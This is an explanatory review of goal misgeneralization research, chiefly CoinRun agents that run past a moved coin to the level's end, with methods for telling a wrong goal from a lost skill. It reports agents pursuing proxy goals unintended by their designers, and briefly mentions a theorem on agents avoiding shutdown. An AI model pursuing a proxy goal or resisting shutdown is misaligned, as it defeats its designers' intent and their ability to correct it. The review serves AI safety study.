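# Goal misgeneralization experiments: which constant features of training do agents keep as goals?

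## The question and the terms needed to test it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of trained AI agents in situations that their training did not contain. The agent keeps its skills, such as avoiding obstacles and finding its way, but uses them to reach something other than what its designers rewarded. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed the name. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published what they describe as the first experiments to demonstrate the failure. In one experiment, an agent learned a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

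Such results raise the question of what goal an agent learns from its training. One answer, the invariance claim, is that the agent keeps whatever stayed constant while everything else varied. If that were right, designers could choose an agent's goal by choosing what to vary. Most of the founding experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks. They test the claim less directly than they first seem to, partly because "stayed constant" can mean several things.

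### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. It plays one level at a time, where a level is a single generated instance of a game, such as one maze. At every step it receives an observation (in most of these experiments, the picture on the screen) and takes an action, such as moving left or jumping. The game gives a reward when the agent brings about the outcome the designers want. The trained network's rule for choosing actions from observations is called its policy. For each observation, the policy gives every available action a probability, and training changes the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable.

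The expectation in "better than expected" comes from a part of the system called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Suppose the critic's estimate halfway through a maze is 0.6. The actions the agent takes from there become more likely if it then earns a reward of 1, and less likely if it earns nothing. The critic learns at the same time by moving its estimates towards the rewards that actually followed.

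The game experiments of Langosco and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of play with the current policy and updating the policy several times on that batch, using the critic's estimates to work out which actions did better than expected. It also clips the training objective, so that changing an action's probability beyond a set margin, typically 20% of its old value, brings no further improvement in the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still begins its technical background with PPO.

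In this set-up, the reward affects the policy only through the updates, which make some actions more likely in some situations. The agent does not observe the reward, and no step in the procedure directly encodes the goal "reach the coin" in the network. After training, the researchers put the agent into new levels and watch where it goes.

### Games that generate their own levels

Most of the experiments modify games from Procgen, a suite of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In every game, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions. Three of the games recur in this literature: CoinRun, a platform game with a coin to collect; Maze, in which a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese; and Heist, a maze with keys, locks and a gem.

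A program generates the levels to stop agents from memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even with levels in random order, agents needed as many as 10,000 of them before they did about as well on new levels as on old ones. Langosco and colleagues typically trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. One training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why small academic groups could do this work.

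However, a generator varies only what it is programmed to vary. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun, the platforms, crates and obstacles change from level to level, but the player always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues used the same generator for training and test levels, so their tests could not show whether an agent was seeking the coin or the right-hand side. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator between training and test, so their test levels are out of distribution, meaning of a kind that did not appear in training.

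### What it takes for a feature to be constant

A usable definition of constancy comes from an image-recognition example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). A network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand on green pasture, and it then fails to recognize cows on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and pasture differs between the countries, but the features by which people recognize a cow do not depend on where it stands.

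Arjovsky and colleagues call the data gathered under one set of conditions an environment. A feature meets their condition if the expected outcome, given the feature, is the same in every environment. Where the reward is either 0 or 1, the expected outcome is simply the probability of reward, so the condition for a feature F becomes:

P(reward | F = f, environment 1) = P(reward | F = f, environment 2)

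This has to hold for every pair of training environments and every value f that occurs in both. To apply it to agents, one can treat each level as an environment and a feature as a fact about the situation, such as "the mouse is at the cheese". Arjovsky and colleagues raise the similar possibility of treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments at the end of their paper.

The condition applies to the relation between a feature and reward. Cheese that appears in a different place in every maze is still a constant feature, because reaching it always earns reward. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses no features at all can also satisfy the condition, while predicting poorly. The invariance claim therefore has to be limited to features that are both constant and informative about reward.

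The best argument for expecting an agent to keep the constant features of training applies when some policy can earn full reward in every level. If such a policy exists, a policy that relies on a feature which sometimes fails will lose reward in the levels where it fails, and training will push against it. Arjovsky and colleagues give a version of this argument for prediction. When an error-free predictor exists, driving the training error to zero moves the network towards the invariant solution, although this takes data from a great many environments.

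The argument fails without that premise, as their own experiment shows. They labelled images of handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. It relied mainly on colour, even though colour's relation to the label varied, because colour predicted the label better on average in training. A second network, trained with an added penalty for relying on relations that varied between environments, reached 66.9% in the test.

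That example concerns image classification and applies to agents only by analogy. But PPO also optimizes an average, with no penalty for unstable relations. Any tendency agents have to keep constant features must therefore come from the reward they would lose by ignoring those features.

### When two features are constant together

The condition cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in training. Suppose the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze. Let A be "the mouse is at the cheese" and B be "the mouse is in the top right corner". In every training situation, A and B are either both true or both false, so the probability of reward given A equals the probability of reward given B in every training maze. If A meets the condition, B does too.

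The same holds for anything else calculated from the training data, including the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues add. Adding another 100,000 mazes of this kind would not change that. Their theory requires training environments that differ enough from one another, and they note that two random subsets of one dataset do not qualify.

In this example the designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, so reaching the cheese is the intended goal. Going to the corner is a proxy goal because it earns similar reward in training but not in some new situations. The corner is also a spurious constant, since it coincides with reward only because of how the generator built the levels. These labels describe what the designers had in mind and don't correspond to anything in the training data.

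Some numbers make this concrete. Say that reaching the cheese pays 1 and everything else pays 0, and compare two agents that navigate perfectly, one heading for the cheese and one for the corner. With the cheese always in the corner, both average 1.0. Now let the generator place the cheese elsewhere in 2% of mazes, and suppose that the corner-seeker earns nothing there (it never stumbles on the cheese along the way). The cheese-seeker still averages 1.0. The corner-seeker averages

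0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

Out of 100,000 mazes, 2,000 can now provide a training signal against pursuing the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels, meaning levels in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal (the corner) at the expense of the intended one (the cheese). The other 98,000 never provide such a signal, because in them any policy that pursues the corner optimally is also optimal for the cheese.

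Strictly, the corner is no longer constant, because being there gives a reward of 1 in most mazes and 0 in the rest. The invariance claim therefore implies that the agent should end up seeking cheese. But the average rewards of the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker differ by only 0.02, so a training run that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score could produce the corner-seeker.

The result also depends on what counts as one environment. Suppose we divide the mazes into batches of 1,000, each with 20 exceptions, and treat each batch as one environment. Going to the corner then earns the reward 98% of the time in every environment, so the corner passes the test for constancy. It fails if each level is its own environment. Single levels are the better choice, because with batches almost any stable mixture of levels would make the proxy look constant.

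On that reading, experiments can test the claim. An agent should drop a feature whose relation to reward changed between training levels, even if the feature led to reward 98% of the time. It should keep an informative feature that stayed constant, provided that no other feature was also constant. The claim doesn't imply which of two constant features an agent will keep, so an agent that chooses the corner over the cheese does not refute it. Such an agent doesn't support the claim much either, because agents would behave the same way if they simply kept whatever was easiest to learn. Agents that keep a feature that varied in training are evidence against the claim.

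When two features fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a network learns. This is usually called inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions before others that fit equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues expect this bias to favour the accidental feature in many cases, because spurious cues are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest, as when a large patch of green is easier to spot than a cow.

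### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that earns little reward in new levels may have kept its skills but pursued something else, or it may have stopped functioning, which is a capability failure. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with CoinRun images whose contrast they had altered, which gave the agent a corrupted picture. Experimenters can learn about an agent's goals only if it kept its skills, so they need a way to tell the two cases apart.

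Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* compares two kinds of description to see which better explains a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. The device description is better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple: "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting". For a Go-playing network, the agent description, "it tries to win", is far shorter than a device description that lists the network's weights, even if the network only reacts to the current board and does not plan.

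To turn this into a calculation, take a trajectory τ, the record of where a system went and what it did. The agent score averages, over all candidate goals R, the probability that a system pursuing R would have produced τ. The device score does the same over all candidate rules d. Each goal and each rule carries a prior weight w:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · w(R), summed over goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · w(d), summed over rules d

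If the agent and device descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when, in an out-of-distribution test, a policy gets low reward and its trajectories have, on average, a higher agent score than device score.

A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, and would do so even if that reward perfectly described what the designers wanted. It differs in this way from an agent that exploits a faulty reward, which scores well on that reward.

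Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld, a board of 20 by 20 squares where a system moves up, down, left or right. The candidate goals were the squares of the board and the true goal, wherever it was. Each candidate rule determined a move based on the type of square ahead, without access to the system's position. The researchers scored four kinds of trajectory. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

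| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

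The method correctly separates the misgeneralizing policy from the broken one. It also gives the misgeneralizing and robust policies the same label, so only the reward distinguishes them. The device label on the third row means little. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of about 69 (50 × ln 4), which suggests that the device description did about as well as chance and was chosen because the agent description did worse.

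This test shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. The researchers generated the trajectories from a script, for instance by taking the shortest path to the old goal, and did not use a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments, and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. In the Procgen games, they watch what the agent does, propose a goal that would explain it, and grant that other goals might explain it too. Most claims about what an agent "wanted" in these experiments rest on this kind of judgment.

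They also name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new levels, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. Both conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them does not guarantee that the agent will adopt the proxy.

### All the goals that fit

The cheese and the corner are two of many goals that fit the same training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent would choose has the highest expected reward according to that function. Krakovna and Kramar note that when the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of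 the level, the set contains functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end.

The set also contains many reward functions that nobody would think of as goals. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in states the agent never visited, so a function stays in the set however those rewards are shuffled. For example, a function that rewards the coin in training levels and the nearest crate in all other levels fits CoinRun training perfectly.

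Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent behaves optimally on its training data. Then a single distinguishing maze is enough to remove the corner goal from the set, because an optimal agent would go to the cheese there, while an agent pursuing the corner would move differently. Real training doesn't guarantee optimal behavior, as the 0.98 example suggests, so an agent may keep pursuing a goal that a perfect learner would have ruled out.

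They also assume, in order to prove a theorem about whether agents avoid being shut down, that training picks a goal from the set at random, with every goal equally likely. They present this as a simplification, and it seems wrong as a description of the Procgen agents. Random picks would give different goals in different training runs, and most of those goals would look arbitrary in a new level. But Langosco and colleagues report that each of their agents' characteristic errors recurred when they repeated the training with different random seeds, and the errors were regular enough to describe in a few words, such as "move right". Something in the network or the training method evidently favours some goals in the set over others. Constancy alone can't explain this, because the coin and the end of the level were equally constant.

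## CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could earn full reward by heading for either. Researchers then moved the coin to see which one the agent would head for.

### The game and the change to it

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level and must pass fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10 in the Procgen version.

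CoinRun's designers intended it to be easy enough for existing training methods to reach a nearly optimal policy for every level, given enough levels and enough time. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, later trained two agents on 100,000 levels each, and these completed 99.25% and 99.35% of levels from the generator's full range. A new layout alone should therefore barely reduce a well-trained agent's success rate.

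The goal misgeneralization experiment first appeared in 2021. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the ordinary game, where the coin always lies at the end. They then put it into newly generated levels where the coin lay at a random place that the agent could reach. The obstacles and the reward stayed the same. (The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a revised version of this one, which still used the name "objective robustness failure" for goal misgeneralization.)

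### Running past the coin

In the test, the agent generally ignored the coin. It avoided the obstacles as competently as before and continued to the right end of the level, sometimes running into the coin, apparently by accident. Koch and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reach the far right.

Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. A level was a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a goal failure if it reached the end without touching the coin.

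The successful levels also need careful interpretation, because an agent can collect many coins without heading for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. They also wrote a simple program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, and it collected the coin 55.50% of the time. Most of the trained agent's successes can therefore be explained by the coin often lying in the path of anything that moves right.

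The remaining 3.63 percentage points are probably too large a difference to be sampling error, given the number of levels. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the difference arose because the agent survived longer and so passed more coins.

In one level they examined, the agent stands at the right-hand wall and jumps up and down forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. This is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than it looks. In training the coin never lay to the left of the character, so the agent had little reason to learn how to turn back, and a missing skill would produce the same behavior. Going back was possible in that level, since another of their agents, which learned to seek the coin without any new rewards, did so. Levels where the coin lies on the agent's route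 give cleaner evidence. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained their own CoinRun agent and show a level in which it jumps over a coin in the middle and keeps going right, although it had the skills to land on the coin.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal definition of intention to these results. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have given up its course of action had it been able to get that outcome anyway. If the coin lies directly in front of the ordinary CoinRun agent at the start, the agent still travels to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to go there. An agent trained with coins in many places does not travel to the end, so it did intend to get the coin. The test avoids the problem of accidental collection because it depends on whether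 the agent changes course, not on how much reward it gets. But it doesn't identify what the ordinary agent was pursuing instead of the coin.

### A small share of misplaced coins

Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. The more often the coin had been placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran to the end of the level without getting it.

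Randomly placed coins had a large effect even when they appeared in only a small share of the training levels. Koch and colleagues plot the frequencies without listing them, but a reader, adamShimi, commented on the graph under the LessWrong version of the paper, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). By his reading, placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels cut goal failures to a third.

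An agent that heads for the end loses even less in training than the figure of 2% suggests, because it picks up many of the misplaced coins by accident. If it collects 59% of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it misses 41%. Over the whole of training, its success rate then falls short of a perfect coin-seeker's in these levels by

0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008,

or fewer than one level in a hundred. Such a small difference in reward seems to have been enough to change what most of the agents' behavior followed.

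One reason may be that PPO learns from time steps, and failed levels can last much longer than successful ones. An agent that has run past the coin may stand at the wall until the limit of 1,000 steps. If, for example, each of the 8 failures in 1,000 levels lasted 1,000 steps and each of the other 992 levels lasted 100, the failures would supply 8,000 steps and the other levels 99,200, so failures would make up about 7% of the training data. The share would be lower if some of the failures were early deaths. But every step spent at the wall would train the critic to predict no reward from being there without a coin.

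The sweep is one of the better pieces of evidence for the invariance claim. Once some coins were placed away from the end of the level, reaching the end no longer had the same relation to reward in every level, but touching the coin still did. The agents shifted towards the coin, as the claim predicts, but how far they shifted depended on the share of levels with a moved coin. If agents simply dropped every feature that was not constant, moving the coin in 1% of levels would have had as much effect as moving it in 10%, and a third of the failures would not have remained at 2%. The threshold was different in other experiments.

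adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins increased. He guessed that the network might learn from a few misplaced coins to do something more complicated than run right, without becoming competent at it. Another possibility is that agents that go after coins meet more hazards, since a coin in a random place may lie next to a monster. An agent that dies halfway can't be counted as having reached the end without the coin. Part of the fall in goal failures could come from agents that no longer reached the end, in which case the fall somewhat overstates how many had learned to collect coins.

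In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind reproduced both the failure and its remedy with a different kind of agent. They used another training method, V-MPO, and a network with a memory, whereas Koch and colleagues' network saw only the current picture. They averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 levels.

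The modified generator places the coin along the level in steps of 10% of the level's length, then drops it until it lands on something solid. Agents trained with the coin always at the end ran to the end at test time and typically ignored a coin in the middle, but they collected coins anywhere in the level if the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% during training.

The figures of 2% and 20% measure different things. In Koch and colleagues' sweep, 2% is the share of training levels in which the coin could be anywhere, so the agents had met a few levels of exactly the kind used in the test. In the DeepMind experiment, 20% is the portion of each level, at the right-hand end, where the coin could be placed. Steps of 10% allow three positions there (80%, 90% and 100% of the way along), so about two thirds of the training levels had a coin short of the end. But no training level had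 a coin in the first three quarters of its length, where many of the test coins lay, so the DeepMind experiment was the harder test of what the agents had learned.

In these training levels, the coin was always rewarded, but it was also always in the last fifth of the level, so constancy alone did not determine what the agents would learn. An agent could have learned to run to the last fifth and only then look for a coin. That policy would have earned full reward in training and run past coins in the middle of the level at test time. Shah and colleagues' agents evidently learned something closer to "go to the coin wherever it appears", so this time they did not rely on the spurious constant. A plausible reason is that an agent that already approaches any coin it sees gains nothing from also checking how far along the level it is. When the coin was always at the very end, by contrast, an agent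 that always ran right had no need to look for it.

### Comparing a visible coin with an invisible one

Running right collects many coins by accident, so the ordinary tests make it hard to tell whether the agent responds to the coin at all. A better comparison uses a coin that the agent can collect but cannot see. The number of invisible coins it collects shows how often its route crosses the coin by chance. This method removes only the sight of the coin and keeps the agent's skills, unlike a comparison with Armstrong and colleagues' program, which moves at random.

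Langosco and colleagues included such a baseline in the 2022 version of their sweep. Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins did better than the baseline, so seeing the coin made it more likely to touch it. The usual summary of the result, that the agent "ignores the coin", is therefore not entirely accurate.

The DeepMind agents gave a different result. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. They take this as a sign that the agent hit coins at random on its way to the end, so "ignores the coin" seems to be an accurate description of this agent.

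The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the agents differed in their training method and in whether they had a memory, and the studies used different measures. Average reward doesn't distinguish deaths from missed coins, so a weak attraction to coins could raise both the number collected and the number of deaths while leaving the average about the same. Armstrong and colleagues' figures do not settle the matter, because their random program is a weaker player than the trained agent and, as they note, their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues plot. A member of Langosco's group confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

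How much the coin influenced an ordinary CoinRun agent therefore remains uncertain and may vary with the training method. But the 2022 baseline shows that an agent can respond to two constant features, strongly to one and weakly to the other. Which goal it "has" then depends partly on which response is stronger in a given level.

### Wall, coin or direction of travel

Several features always occurred together at the end of the level in training. There was a wall, the character was as far right as it could go, and it had got there by moving right. An agent could respond to any of these, and moving the coin does not show which one.

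Langosco and colleagues investigated this by examining the critic as well as the policy. The critic discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 90% as much as a coin now (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). An accurate critic's estimate should therefore rise as the character nears the coin, but this requires some sign in the picture that the coin is near. In the training levels, both the coin and the end wall provided one.

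The researchers compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, using 950 images. The estimate was high at the end of the level in either case, so the critic had evidently learned to assign a high value to the end itself. They also mapped how strongly each part of the image affected the estimate. The end wall had a large influence in both training and test levels, while the coin had one only occasionally. From these maps they conclude only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

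To test the policy, the researchers changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If the arrivals were independent, the agent is unlikely to stop at the wall more than about 2.6% of the time (3 divided by 114, a standard rule of thumb). Yet the critic's estimate was highest on the near side of the wall.

The policy and the critic had therefore kept different features. If the policy had steered towards whatever the critic rated most highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Instead it kept going, as expected if the policy had learned to move right. In ordinary levels the wall is solid, so moving right always ends at the wall and the difference would not have been visible.

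The policy can pick actions that the critic rates as poor because, as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. The critic only helps to train the policy, and even then it can correct the policy only in situations that occur. No training level had a wall that the character could walk through, so the character never moved beyond the wall, and the policy never received an update that made doing so less likely.

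The policy and the critic are small networks on top of one shared network that processes the picture, so they receive the same visual information as well as the same levels and rewards. But the critic has to produce a number that rises as the coin gets closer, and it needs a landmark to do that. The policy only has to pick an action, and moving right was a good choice nearly everywhere, so it had little need for a landmark. This difference probably explains why the critic came to depend on the wall and the policy did not.

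The critic's lower estimate beyond the wall is weak evidence, because the scene there was unlike anything in training and the estimate may be only a guess. Its high estimates at the wall without a coin are more informative, because the missing coin was the only change to a familiar scene. This uncertainty about the critic doesn't affect the evidence from the policy's behavior.

Koch and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that the agent learned to favor the end of the level because the policy for getting there, moving as far right as possible, is simple in terms of actions. The result with the permeable wall supports this explanation. They also list conditions that make a network more likely to learn a proxy. One of these fits CoinRun well, since the true reward is sparse, coming once at the end of a level, while a proxy such as progress to the right is available at every step.

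"Move right" may not be a goal at all. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, it resembles a device description, which gives a rule for what to do, more than an agent description, which names something to achieve. But the CoinRun agent does much more than hold down one key, because it has to time its jumps and avoid enemies to keep going. The description "it is trying to get further right" predicts this behavior fairly well. The usual summary, "it wants to reach the end of the level", is slightly wrong about what happens when the end is no longer a barrier.

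The invariance claim doesn't explain which features the agent kept, because at least three (the coin, the wall and the direction) were equally constant in training. One training run produced a critic that relied mainly on the wall and a policy that relied mainly on the direction, with perhaps a weak response to the coin. The claim would also be consistent with any other combination of these features.

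### What CoinRun networks detect

Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun network in 2020, before anyone had moved the coin. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They used attribution, a method that divides the critic's estimate among the features a given layer detects. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers (the layers that process the picture), they found separate features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and several kinds of wall and edge. Coins generally raised the critic's estimate, and enemies lowered it.

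The network's coin feature once misidentified a bent, yellowish-brown patch of scenery beside a wall as a coin, which raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98% for a single step.

To check their interpretation of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it could no longer detect some of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. They made the same kind of edit for enemies moving left. These edits are good evidence that the hazard features affected behavior. Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin feature, so there is evidence only that it affected the critic's estimate.

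jbkjr and Langosco ran this published network in their levels with randomly placed coins. Like their own agents, it went past the coin to the end of the level unless it ran into the coin by accident. The network had assigned a positive value to coins in ordinary levels, but this did not make the agent seek them when they were placed elsewhere.

Hilton and colleagues give a toy example that helps to explain how this can happen, although they used it to explain why some features move the estimate in the opposite direction to the one expected. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table shows these two possibilities and a third in which the coin adds nothing.

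| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

In ordinary levels, only the "both in view" column matters, and the three networks are identical in that column. They differ only when the coin is not at the end of the level. The later finding that the critic's estimate stays high at the end without a coin rules out the middle row for Langosco and colleagues' agents, but it fits either of the other rows.

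jbkjr and Langosco also applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the levels with random coins. There, the coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the critic's estimate. Instead of one clear coin feature, they found several features that responded to coins along with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground. They call these results somewhat inconclusive. A clearer sign came from following the critic's estimate through one complete run, in which it rose far more when the right-hand wall came close than it did for the coin. adamShimi asked whether they had tried this with several runs. The test with 950 images, which came later, rests on much more data.

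Jacob Hilton replied under the post that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the post's analysis of the network's internals. The most basic was that the analysis mixed two slightly different versions of CoinRun. His network came from the original game, while the levels with random coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the gray squares in the top left corner of the picture. Those squares show the character's speed and direction. The network has no memory, so it relied on them to judge motion from a single picture. The test therefore removed information the network used as well as moving the coin, and the missing squares could explain some of the change in the network's features.

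Hilton also pointed out that the researchers had used the altered levels both to pick out the most important features and to measure how much each contributed. If the coin feature contributed less in those levels, the method might not have picked it out, and the feature would seem to have vanished when it had only weakened. He suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions in the altered ones.

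He added that the contribution might be weaker because the lower layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or because the upper layers give less weight to that response. He expected a mixture of the two. This distinction matters for identifying which feature the agent kept, because in the first case the network fails to recognize the coin, while in the second it recognizes the coin but makes little use of it. He also warned against judging a feature by the example pictures that activate it most strongly. These are extreme cases, and most may contain coins even if the feature depends only slightly on coins.

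The 2020 study contains a hint that recognition was part of the problem. The character is always at the center of the picture. In ordinary levels it approaches the coin from the left, and the level ends when it touches the coin, so coins never appeared in the left half of the picture and the coin feature was mostly inactive there. The feature also responded strongly to the square that shows the character moving right at full speed. It was therefore narrower than the researchers' label, closer to "coin ahead on the right". An agent at the wall with the coin behind it, as in Armstrong and colleagues' example, might have no feature that registers the coin.

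The invariance claim describes the coin as the designers see it, as one object with a constant relation to reward. But a network builds its features from the pictures it receives, and those features may not match what the designers see. Hilton and colleagues found that the match depended on how much the training levels varied. A network trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of them, but its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the smooth rise of the critic's estimate suggested that it had memorized how long each level lasted. Features that people could recognize became common only with many more levels.

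They propose that such features tend to arise if and only if training is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction, and they call the idea highly unproven. The ratings behind it were subjective, and the two researchers who made them sometimes disagreed widely. The idea seems consistent with what happened with the coin. The generator varied the arrangement of platforms and hazards, and the network learned to recognize them wherever they were. But the generator never varied the coin's position relative to the end of the level, and the network's coin feature remained tied to the setting in which coins had appeared.

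Work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) suggests that a CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. They wanted an agent to notice when it was in an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. The ordinary agent asked for help whenever its policy was uncertain about which action to take. It rarely asked when it saw a coin in the wrong place, and asked most often after it had reached the right-hand wall.

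Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent had little chance to learn what to do at the wall, because during training the coin ended the level there.

They then gave an anomaly detector the activations of the policy's second-to-last layer. This led the agent to ask for help earlier in the level, but they found no connection between when it asked and when a misplaced coin appeared. Asking at random moments worked about as well.

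In their most informative comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks directly on levels with random coins to decide when the expert should take over. The network that received the picture on the screen called on the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the activity of the ordinary agent's second-to-last layer called on the expert in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to do so near ledges, which was a good strategy for a network that could not tell where the coin was, because coins often lay on ledges in these levels. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not encode whether the coin exists.

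That conclusion is compatible with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, though the two groups studied different agents. The feature was in a middle layer, and a network can detect something and then discard that information before the layers that choose the action. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with Langosco and colleagues' agent, which did better with a visible coin than with an invisible one, so information about the coin must have influenced its actions.

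The evidence is also indirect. Training rewarded the network that received the agent's internal state for any strategy that worked, and asking near ledges worked well. The network might have learned to rely on ledges even if some faint information about the coin was available, much as the original agent learned to run right when the coin was in full view. Training a simple classifier to predict from that layer whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test, because ledges alone would not give it the right answer.

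## The maze with cheese in the corner

Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's training levels was enough to turn most agents towards it. Agents in the same research group's maze experiment were harder to correct. They kept relying on the reward's earlier location even after it no longer predicted the reward exactly.

### From a green arrow to a piece of cheese

The design goes back to 2019, when Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the experiment he most wanted someone to run. An agent would learn to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The intended goal was to reach the end of the maze, so an agent that competently went to the arrow instead would show goal misgeneralization. In a companion list, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger also suggested changing the network's capacity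 and inductive biases to see whether agents then used different proxies for the intended goal.

Hubinger worried that such an experiment could show something trivial. If two reward functions agree on everything in training, it is not very surprising when the agent follows the wrong one. He hoped for environments where proxies arose more naturally, and expected agents to prefer proxies that are easy to pursue or simple to specify in terms of their observations.

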